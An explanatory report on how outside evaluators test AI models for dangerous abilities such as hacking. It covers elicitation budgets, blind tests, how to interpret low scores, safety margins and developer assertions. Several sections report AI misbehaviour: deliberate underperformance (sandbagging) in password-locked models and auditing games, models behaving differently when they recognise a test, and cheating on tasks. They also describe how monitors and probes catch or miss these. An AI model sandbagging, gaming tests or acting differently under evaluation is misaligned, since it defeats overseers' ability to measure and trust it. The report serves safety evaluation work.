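AISI cites research that found elicitation could improve performance as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computation. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured what an attacker could gain from a small, fixed budget. Their agent, which used a 32-billion-parameter open model, solved 58 percent of 36 held-out hacking puzzles in single attempts. With eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics chip, costing less than $36, they raised this score by more than 40 percent, which puts it at 81 percent or higher, or about 29 puzzles, up from 21.

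Some of the gain came from extra tries, because the 58 percent was for single attempts and the best results came from allowing several. The gains were also largest where an attacker could start afresh after each failure, which isn't possible with, for example, a login page that locks after a few wrong passwords. The puzzles came from a competition for high-school students, so the same spending might produce smaller gains on harder ones.

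Letting the model revise its instructions after each failure gave the best return and worked better than simply trying again. The model did this without human help, so an evaluator who never sees the model can build the same loop into a test and get part of the benefit of revision. The loop needs a reliable scorer and, like any feedback during a test, suits only some threats. The evaluator should also report the score on first attempts, to show how much the revisions added.

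The UK institute, AISI, made a more recent before-and-after comparison, though it changed the token budget rather than the prompts. On its hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. AISI warns that a hypothetical model scoring 5 percent with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, which could take it past a safety threshold. AISI couldn't tell exactly how much of the improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the models.

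Evaluators have to decide when to stop spending. Irregular, which worked with AISI on this, proposes tracking the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $6 each and two succeed, each success costs $30. This figure is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed, falls as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. That point shows what an attack would cost an efficient criminal, but evaluators who stop there could miss a rare success on the most dangerous task.

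Evaluators can also use the likely attacker to judge how much elicitation is enough. AISI considers how well different attackers could apply these techniques, how much they know about the subject and how much computation they can afford. If the threat is a criminal gang, a test that leaves out $36 worth of improvements underestimates the risk.

### Why some abilities resist prompting

Better prompts and scaffolds reveal an ability only if the model will show it in response to some reasonable request. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) lists several ways training could prevent that. A developer might try to erase dangerous knowledge but only hide it. Training a model to stop refusing might remove its open refusals but leave it underperforming without saying so. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail safety tests. A future model might also deliberately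 underperform for reasons of its own, which researchers call sandbagging.

Researchers study this problem with password-locked models, which they train to do badly unless the input contains a particular password. They can then supply the password to confirm that the model still has the ability, while other people try to recover it without the password.

A prompt can bring out only what the model already does in response to some input. If training has tied an ability to an arbitrary cue, the evaluator has to guess the cue. One model that Taylor and colleagues studied did well on hacking tasks when its list of available tools was indented by two spaces and badly when it was indented by the usual four. An evaluator could rewrite the task instructions for weeks without thinking to change the indentation.

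Some hidden abilities are harder to recover than others. A password-locked model has learned to give wrong answers when the password is missing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a further step called circuit breaking, which is meant to make the ability harder to recover by training the model's internal representations to differ as well.

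In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues tried to recover abilities from both kinds of model. On multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons, prompting worked on both, especially when they combined several methods. Showing the model worked examples helped, as did writing the first words of its reply and letting it continue. But on programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the abilities of the circuit-broken models.

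One possible reason is that a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a program has to be right from beginning to end. If so, hacking is more like the programming tasks, and the multiple-choice result shouldn't reassure evaluators.

### Fine-tuning as a way in

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that evaluators can often recover a hidden ability by training the model on a few high-quality demonstrations, even when these all come from a narrow subject area. Evaluators who have no demonstrations but can judge the model's answers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the better ones. That often worked too, but less reliably.

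Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK institute, tested fine-tuning against people who were trying to defeat it. A red team prepared five models and set up two of them to perform below their ability. A blue team had to find those two. It spent 160 person-hours on the models without training them, then another 80 with permission to train them. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be underperforming in this way.

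| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on most tasks by imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid ability only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | An honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

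Without training the models, the blue team was right only about Oak. It suspected all three honest models and was wrongly confident that only Cedar was safe to release. Cedar's transcripts had looked normal because the red team had trained it to make the same kind of mistakes as a real, weaker model. With training, the blue team caught Cedar and stopped suspecting Maple but lost its confidence about Oak, so it ended up right about two of the five models.

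Taylor and colleagues are more optimistic about fine-tuning than that result suggests. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task restored both dishonest models to full performance. The blue team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking tasks, but the later analysis indicates that it would have caught Oak.

The demonstration had to come from the same kind of task. Training on tasks where the model wasn't sandbagging did not work, and neither did training it to stop refusing. In the 2024 study, examples from a restricted subject area had often been enough, and *The Elicitation Game* had some success with training against refusals. The way the red team built its models may explain the difference. Oak, for instance, was built to sandbag on only one kind of task. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging should therefore train on examples as close as possible to the scored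 tasks, without using the scored tasks.

Fine-tuning sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a rise doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. This made the blue team's job harder, but it is less of a problem for a dangerous capability test, which measures what the model can do, not whether it was honest. If the score jumps after a single example, the model probably had most of the skill already, since one example can hardly teach it to hack. After thousands of examples, some of the skill may be new, and the evaluator should ask whether an attacker could afford the same training.

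An evaluator can prepare demonstrations before getting access to the model. Solutions written to debug the tasks are a good starting point once they are converted into full transcripts in the scaffold's format. The hardest tasks may have no human solution, in which case reinforcement learning is the main alternative. If the developer won't let outsiders train the model, its own staff could train it on the evaluator's examples, though the staff would then see them.

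An important weakness of these experiments is that researchers deliberately built the hidden abilities into open models much weaker than today's best, and used tests with clear right answers. A model that hides an ability because of its own goals might be harder to unlock, but it might also be easier to catch if it writes down its plans.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects their results. Several leading models have speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested.

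Apollo's most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages where the model reasoned about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An ordinary API doesn't allow such edits.

Models can notice that they are being tested without writing it down. Anthropic looked for signs of this awareness in the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview. It found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent and written awareness at a rate of 0.8 percent. Another Anthropic tool, which describes internal states in ordinary language, found signs of awareness 16 percent of the time, although the model never mentioned it. An evaluator who searched only the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

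All this is stronger evidence about how models behave than about what they can do. A model that acts more honestly in a test may still try its hardest to solve a hacking puzzle. But a model's behavior can also affect how capable it appears. Apollo reports that in its experiments older models, such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes deliberately underperformed on ability tests. METR has also warned that capable models may moderate their performance, and has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch deliberate underperformance.

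Apollo Research wants evaluators to be able to fine-tune a model, read its raw reasoning, examine its internal states, and test a version with fewer safeguards. It also wants outsiders to be able to suppress a model's awareness of being tested where the developer can do so. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found that some kinds of bad behaviour increased. Apollo would benefit from such access, though some of its figures come from Anthropic, one of the developers that would have to provide it.

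Internal states are hard to interpret, however. In the UK institute's game, the blue team used probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal states. The probes correctly pointed to one of the dishonest models on many tasks and worked much better than reading transcripts. But they also raised false alarms over the harmless double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Manipulating internal states to recover an ability also has a mixed record. In *The Elicitation Game*, one such method, steering, didn't work even on the multiple-choice questions. For most tests of dangerous abilities, evaluators would gain more from time to revise and permission to fine-tune than from access to internal states.

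Developers can object that this much access would put their secrets at risk. Apollo replies that sensitive tests could take place in protected, isolated environments, but it leaves the technical details to researchers and concedes that much of the infrastructure hasn't been built. It also argues that outsiders should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative would work as well. That argument doesn't fully answer the objection, since a company can screen and supervise its employees more closely than it can outsiders.

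A developer could limit the risk by offering a switch that suppresses test awareness, without revealing how the switch works. The evaluator would run the same tasks with the switch on and off and compare the scores. Letting the evaluator read the model's internal states directly is riskier. Pour Demain's trial showed that an enclave can keep the weights private while outsiders study a very large model, but the internal states may also contain valuable information. The developer might therefore insist that the analysis also run inside the enclave, so that only the results leave it.

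## What a low score from a blind test can show

A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task under the conditions of the test, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the prompt, scaffold or budget may have held it back. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* treats a success as a lower bound on a model's abilities and argues that failures set no upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has brought out a model's full abilities.

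The paper's example is GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark. At first the model exploited only 5 percent of the memory flaws in one category. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them given several. GPT-4 Turbo is long obsolete, but GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games differed by as much as 80 points between scaffolds.

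A low score is some evidence that a model lacks an ability. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to detect the ability if the model had it.

### How far a low score should change one's mind

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model can break into a certain kind of network, and that the test never credits a model with an ability it lacks. Of 100 such models, 30 would have the ability. A blind test that detects the ability 60 percent of the time would find it in 18 of them and miss it in 12. The 70 models without the ability would also fail, so 82 would get a low score. Twelve of those 82, or about 15 percent, could break in.

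If the evaluator could revise the test after watching the model, and so detect the ability 90 percent of the time, only 73 models would get a low score. Three of them, about 4 percent, could break in. In general, if *p* is the chance before the test and *d* is the detection rate, the chance that remains after a low score is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

| Chance before the test | After a low score, 60% detection | After a low score, 90% detection |
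|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 15% | 4% |
| 60% | 38% | 13% |
| 90% | 78% | 47% |

The evaluator's starting estimate that the target can do the task matters as much as the quality of the test. If the target's predecessor almost completed the task, the evaluator might reasonably start at 90 percent. A low score on a blind test should then make the evaluator suspect a problem with the test before concluding that the target can't do the task.

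A second blind test helps only if it would miss the ability for different reasons than the first. If two tests each detect the ability 60 percent of the time and their misses are unrelated, both will miss it 16 percent of the time. Low scores on both would then reduce an initial 30 percent chance that the model has the ability to about 6 percent. If both tests use a scaffold that can't read the model's commands, the second adds nothing.

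Real tests also produce some false positives, mostly through cheating. If 10 percent of the models that lack the ability scored high on a blind test, a high score would mean a 72 percent chance that the model has the ability. The chance after a low score would rise only from 15 to 16 percent.

### Estimating the detection rate

The 60 and 90 percent are assumptions. An evaluator can estimate the real rate by rehearsing on public models:

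1. Freeze a test before a new model comes out, using only older models to debug it.
2. When the model is public, run the frozen test on it and record which abilities it detects.
3. Spend several weeks revising the test on that model, then score it again on tasks kept out of the tuning.
4. Of the abilities that the revised test detects, count how many the frozen test had found.

Suppose that, across several models, the revised test detects 20 abilities and the frozen one had found only 12 of them. The frozen test's estimated detection rate is 60 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 percent. In the example above, the chance that the model has the ability despite a low score could therefore be from 8 to 22 percent. The cases should come from several models and developers, because a single fault could spoil every result for one model.

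This method overstates the detection rate, because the revised test will miss some abilities too. If the revised test finds 90 percent of a model's abilities, and the frozen test finds 60 percent of those, the frozen test's true detection rate is 54 percent. Public models may also be easier to test than unreleased ones, because their developers have published advice on using them.

Two of METR's evaluations suggest that the rate varies a lot between models. With o1-preview in 2024, small changes to the scaffold turned a poor result into one that matched the best public model. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a year later, METR looked hard for missed ability and found little, so a frozen version of its test would have given nearly the same answer. Two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's own, seemed to do worse than METR's. The model had 32 million tokens per attempt, the most METR had allowed, but improved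 only modestly beyond 5 million. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, well within the margin of error.

An evaluator can also make a low score on a blind test more informative by including easy tasks that use the same tools. Suppose a blind test misses the ability in 40 percent of capable models, and half of those misses come from faults that ruin every task, such as unreadable commands. A model would fail the easy tasks too if such a fault were present, and the evaluator would void the result. If these faults are equally common among models without the ability, a low score from a model that passed the easy tasks leaves about a 10 percent chance that the model has the ability, compared with 15 percent without the check. However, one test in five would give no result.

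### Why more attempts don't solve the problem

A model that fails a task 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate above zero. If the attempts are independent, an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 14 percent. This limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/20), is the highest rate that would produce 20 straight failures at least 5 percent of the time.

Even taken at face value, that bound is weak. An attacker who succeeds 14 percent of the time has about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With 100 failures in a row, the bound falls to 3 percent and the attacker's chance over ten attempts falls to 26 percent.

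But the bound applies only to the prompt, scaffold and budget that the evaluator used. If the scaffold can't read the model's commands, the model will fail all 10,000 runs. The formula then gives an upper limit of 0.03 percent, but that limit holds only for the broken scaffold. Similarly, if the token cap cuts runs off, repeating them only confirms that the cap was too low.

Published confidence intervals have a similar limit. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and METR attributes much of that width to chance in which tasks the suite contains. When METR dropped the seven faulty tasks and counted cheating as success, the interval became 2 hours to 17.4 hours. Those two choices nearly tripled the upper end. METR thought that disqualifying the cheating was fair and that even the longer estimate was far from concerning, but it could make those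 judgments only because it had read the runs. Its monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff confirmed 14.

### Safety margins

The score that triggers action has to be low enough to allow for improvements after the test. People find better prompts, tools and scaffolds for the same model, and the developer keeps training new versions.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, describes two common ways to measure this safety buffer. It can be measured in months or in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computation. The developer then picks a test result that means the model is still one buffer away from danger, which should leave time to prepare safeguards.

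The wider margin for a blind test comes on top of this buffer. Suppose a 20-hour time horizon would be dangerous, and better tools might multiply a model's horizon by 1.5 before the next test. If the blind test might also understate the horizon by a factor of 2, the developer should act when the measured horizon reaches 20 / (1.5 × 2), or about 6.7 hours. If evaluators could revise the test until it understated the horizon by a factor of only 1.3, the developer could wait until about 10 hours. Developers who want to avoid adding costly safeguards too early therefore have their own reason to let evaluators revise the test.

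METR's margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was much wider. METR started from the model's estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and projected OpenAI's past rate of progress forward. It assumed that the company might have had an equally good model 60 days before the release, and took a value that only 2.5 percent of its simulations exceeded. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. After seeing confidential information from OpenAI, METR set a conservative limit of 20 hours for the next six months, more than seven times the measured horizon. It judged that even a 20-hour model would be unlikely to cause the catastrophes it was studying.

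It is hard to say whether the limit held. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, shortly after the six months ended, and its estimates were above or below 20 hours depending on how it treated cheating.

Any buffer also depends on warning signs coming before the danger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* objects that the warning sign and the dangerous ability could arrive together, for instance if one new elicitation method improved both. Full break-ins on the Zero Energy hacking range jumped suddenly between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which shows how little warning a developer might get.

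Evaluators can narrow the margin by testing again. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that no developer can build a test that stands in for everyone who might improve a model after release. It suggests testing against the methods available today, then repeating the test as methods improve. This works while the weights stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public or stolen, nobody can recall the model, even if a later test reveals a problem.

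A blind evaluator should include repeat runs in the agreement. After the public release, the evaluator can usually query the model as a customer and then revise the test, though the public version may refuse many of the tasks.

### How much elicitation is enough

Evaluators can almost always find a way to get a slightly better score, so they need a reason to stop. Shah and colleagues aim for the score that a motivated attacker could reach with a comparable amount of work on prompts, fine-tuning and extra computation. A cautious evaluator could do more and better work than any likely attacker would, but Shah and colleagues think this is probably a poor use of effort. They leave open how much work is the right amount.

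Redwood Research splits the question in two. Human-bounding elicitation is meant to find out how much a person could get out of the model by prompting it, building tools for it or training it. Generalization-bounding elicitation is meant to find out what the model might do in use that it didn't do in the test, because something in its real work brings out the behaviour.

An evaluator can compare the test team with the attackers it stands in for. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team is larger and probably more skilled than all such terrorists combined, and both groups can read the same published research. If the team fails, the terrorists probably would too. A hostile government is much harder to compare with a test team because its skills and resources are largely secret.

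A blind test does badly on this comparison however large the team is, because the evaluators never work with the model they are testing. A criminal who buys access on launch day can see that the model has misread a command, fix the problem and try again. Blind evaluators can't do this, so one patient amateur might get past an obstacle that stopped a blind team of 100 experts.

The evaluator can make up for some of this with advantages the attacker lacks, such as a helpful-only model and a token budget far larger than the attacker could afford. Those advantages last only until someone steals the weights, because a thief could cheaply remove the refusals and would then have the same advantages and unlimited time.

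The second kind of elicitation is even harder because a model might underperform deliberately. Redwood Research lists three signs that it isn't: the model can't think of the strategy, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. The first sign is no longer very reassuring. Redwood Research judged that the models available at the time could barely reason this way, but METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell when it was being tested. A blind evaluator can still check the other two signs from scores alone if the plan includes enough easy tasks and the same test on earlier models.

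Even after fine-tuning on human demonstrations, a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the capability, because models may work best in ways that no person would demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training such an agent to imitate people could make it perform worse.

### What a developer's word can add

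Developers know things about a model, such as how they trained it and which tools most improve its performance, that an outsider could learn only with far more access. Evaluators can ask developers for written assertions on these points. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a summary of OpenAI's answers.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted | What METR could check |
|---|---|---|
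| Training had not made the results misleading | Relevant abilities had not been artificially suppressed, and no direct training pressure had taught the model to hide misaligned reasoning | 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, which showed no sign of deliberate underperformance |
| The model was not suddenly much better at underperforming or tampering | Its measured abilities fitted the trend from scaling up training | METR's own estimate, which was on trend with GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes |
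| OpenAI's evidence agreed with METR's | OpenAI knew of nothing that contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | Two other scaffolds and a very large token budget, neither of which changed the result |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work, and some human oversight covered any security-critical tasks | Nothing that testing through an API could reveal |
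| The 20-hour limit was reasonable | Confidential information | METR saw the information, but readers can't |

METR took these assertions on trust, and its conclusion depended on them. If OpenAI had withheld a tool that doubled the model's horizon, the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes would have become almost 27 hours, beyond the range in which METR had argued the risk was low.

METR's checks made deliberate underperformance less likely but couldn't rule it out. An AI monitor flagged seven runs as possible cases, and staff found that all seven were false alarms. In earlier tests, the monitor had caught 79 percent of artificial examples. METR called its evidence on this point weak.

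The answers also took time. METR sent its questions on 5 November, the day after it first got access, and received answers to the most critical ones on 10 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It had a preliminary report ready on 14 November. Some testing windows are shorter than the five-day wait for answers, so a blind evaluator should send its questions with the test or before it.

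OpenAI updated its answers for GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR concluded that the model did not meet "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model also falls short of the lower threshold, "High". METR's published conclusion neither supports nor contradicts that claim, and a reader who knows only that outsiders tested the model could easily miss the difference between the two conclusions.

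Assertions are more useful when the developer shares the evidence behind them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of an Anthropic risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. According to METR, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field, neither of which a blind evaluator has before a launch.

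In the earlier calculation, a credible assertion lowers the starting estimate. Suppose the developer reports that its own staff spent a month trying and failing to get the model to break into such a network, and the evaluator's estimate falls from 30 percent to 10. A low score on the blind test then leaves about a 4 percent chance that the model can do it, the same as the revised test achieved without any assertion. But the improvement depends entirely on the developer's honesty and competence.

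Evaluators should therefore ask for statements that could be proven false, such as "Our best result on these tasks was 3 successes in 50, with this scaffold and this budget." Outsiders can test that claim once the model is public, whereas "We know of no problems" is almost impossible to disprove.

### What to disclose and what to conclude

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good model for disclosure. It gives a dated history of access, including the bug, and says which statements METR took on trust. A report on a blind test should disclose:

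- which version of the model ran, who ran it, when, and how many runs the developer made in total
- what the evaluator fixed in advance, which stand-in models the test was debugged on, and every later change
- the prompts, scaffold, settings and token budget, or a reason for withholding them
- the number of attempts at each task, with separate counts of refusals, malformed replies, crashes and runs that hit a limit
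- which transcripts someone outside the developer read
- the assumed detection rate and safety margin, and the evidence for both
- the developer's assertions, each marked as checked or unchecked
- who could edit the report or block its publication
- when the evaluator will repeat the test, and what would trigger an earlier repeat

The strongest conclusion you can draw from a low score depends on what access the evaluator had. Each row below assumes that the evaluator used that access well and left no known fault unresolved.

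| Access | Strongest conclusion from a low score |
|---|---|
| A total score from the developer | The model failed these tasks in this set-up, if the developer ran the test as agreed |
| The score and full transcripts, but no chance to revise | The same, and no obvious refusal, broken tool or token limit explains the failures |
| Queries and enough time to revise | Someone with similar skill, time and money probably couldn't get the model to do these tasks by prompting it and building tools for it |
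| Revision, a helpful-only model and fine-tuning | A thief with the weights, but no more skill or money than the evaluators, probably couldn't either |
| All of these, with evidence about training and internal use that the evaluator has checked | The model probably lacks the ability, and the stated risk is low until the next test if progress stays on trend |

Even evaluators with access to a model can be limited in what they can conclude from testing it. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5, it had enough time for some revision. But it was asking whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. The answer depends partly on what happens inside the company. Anthropic reports that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, but evaluators can't confirm that by running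 tasks through an API.
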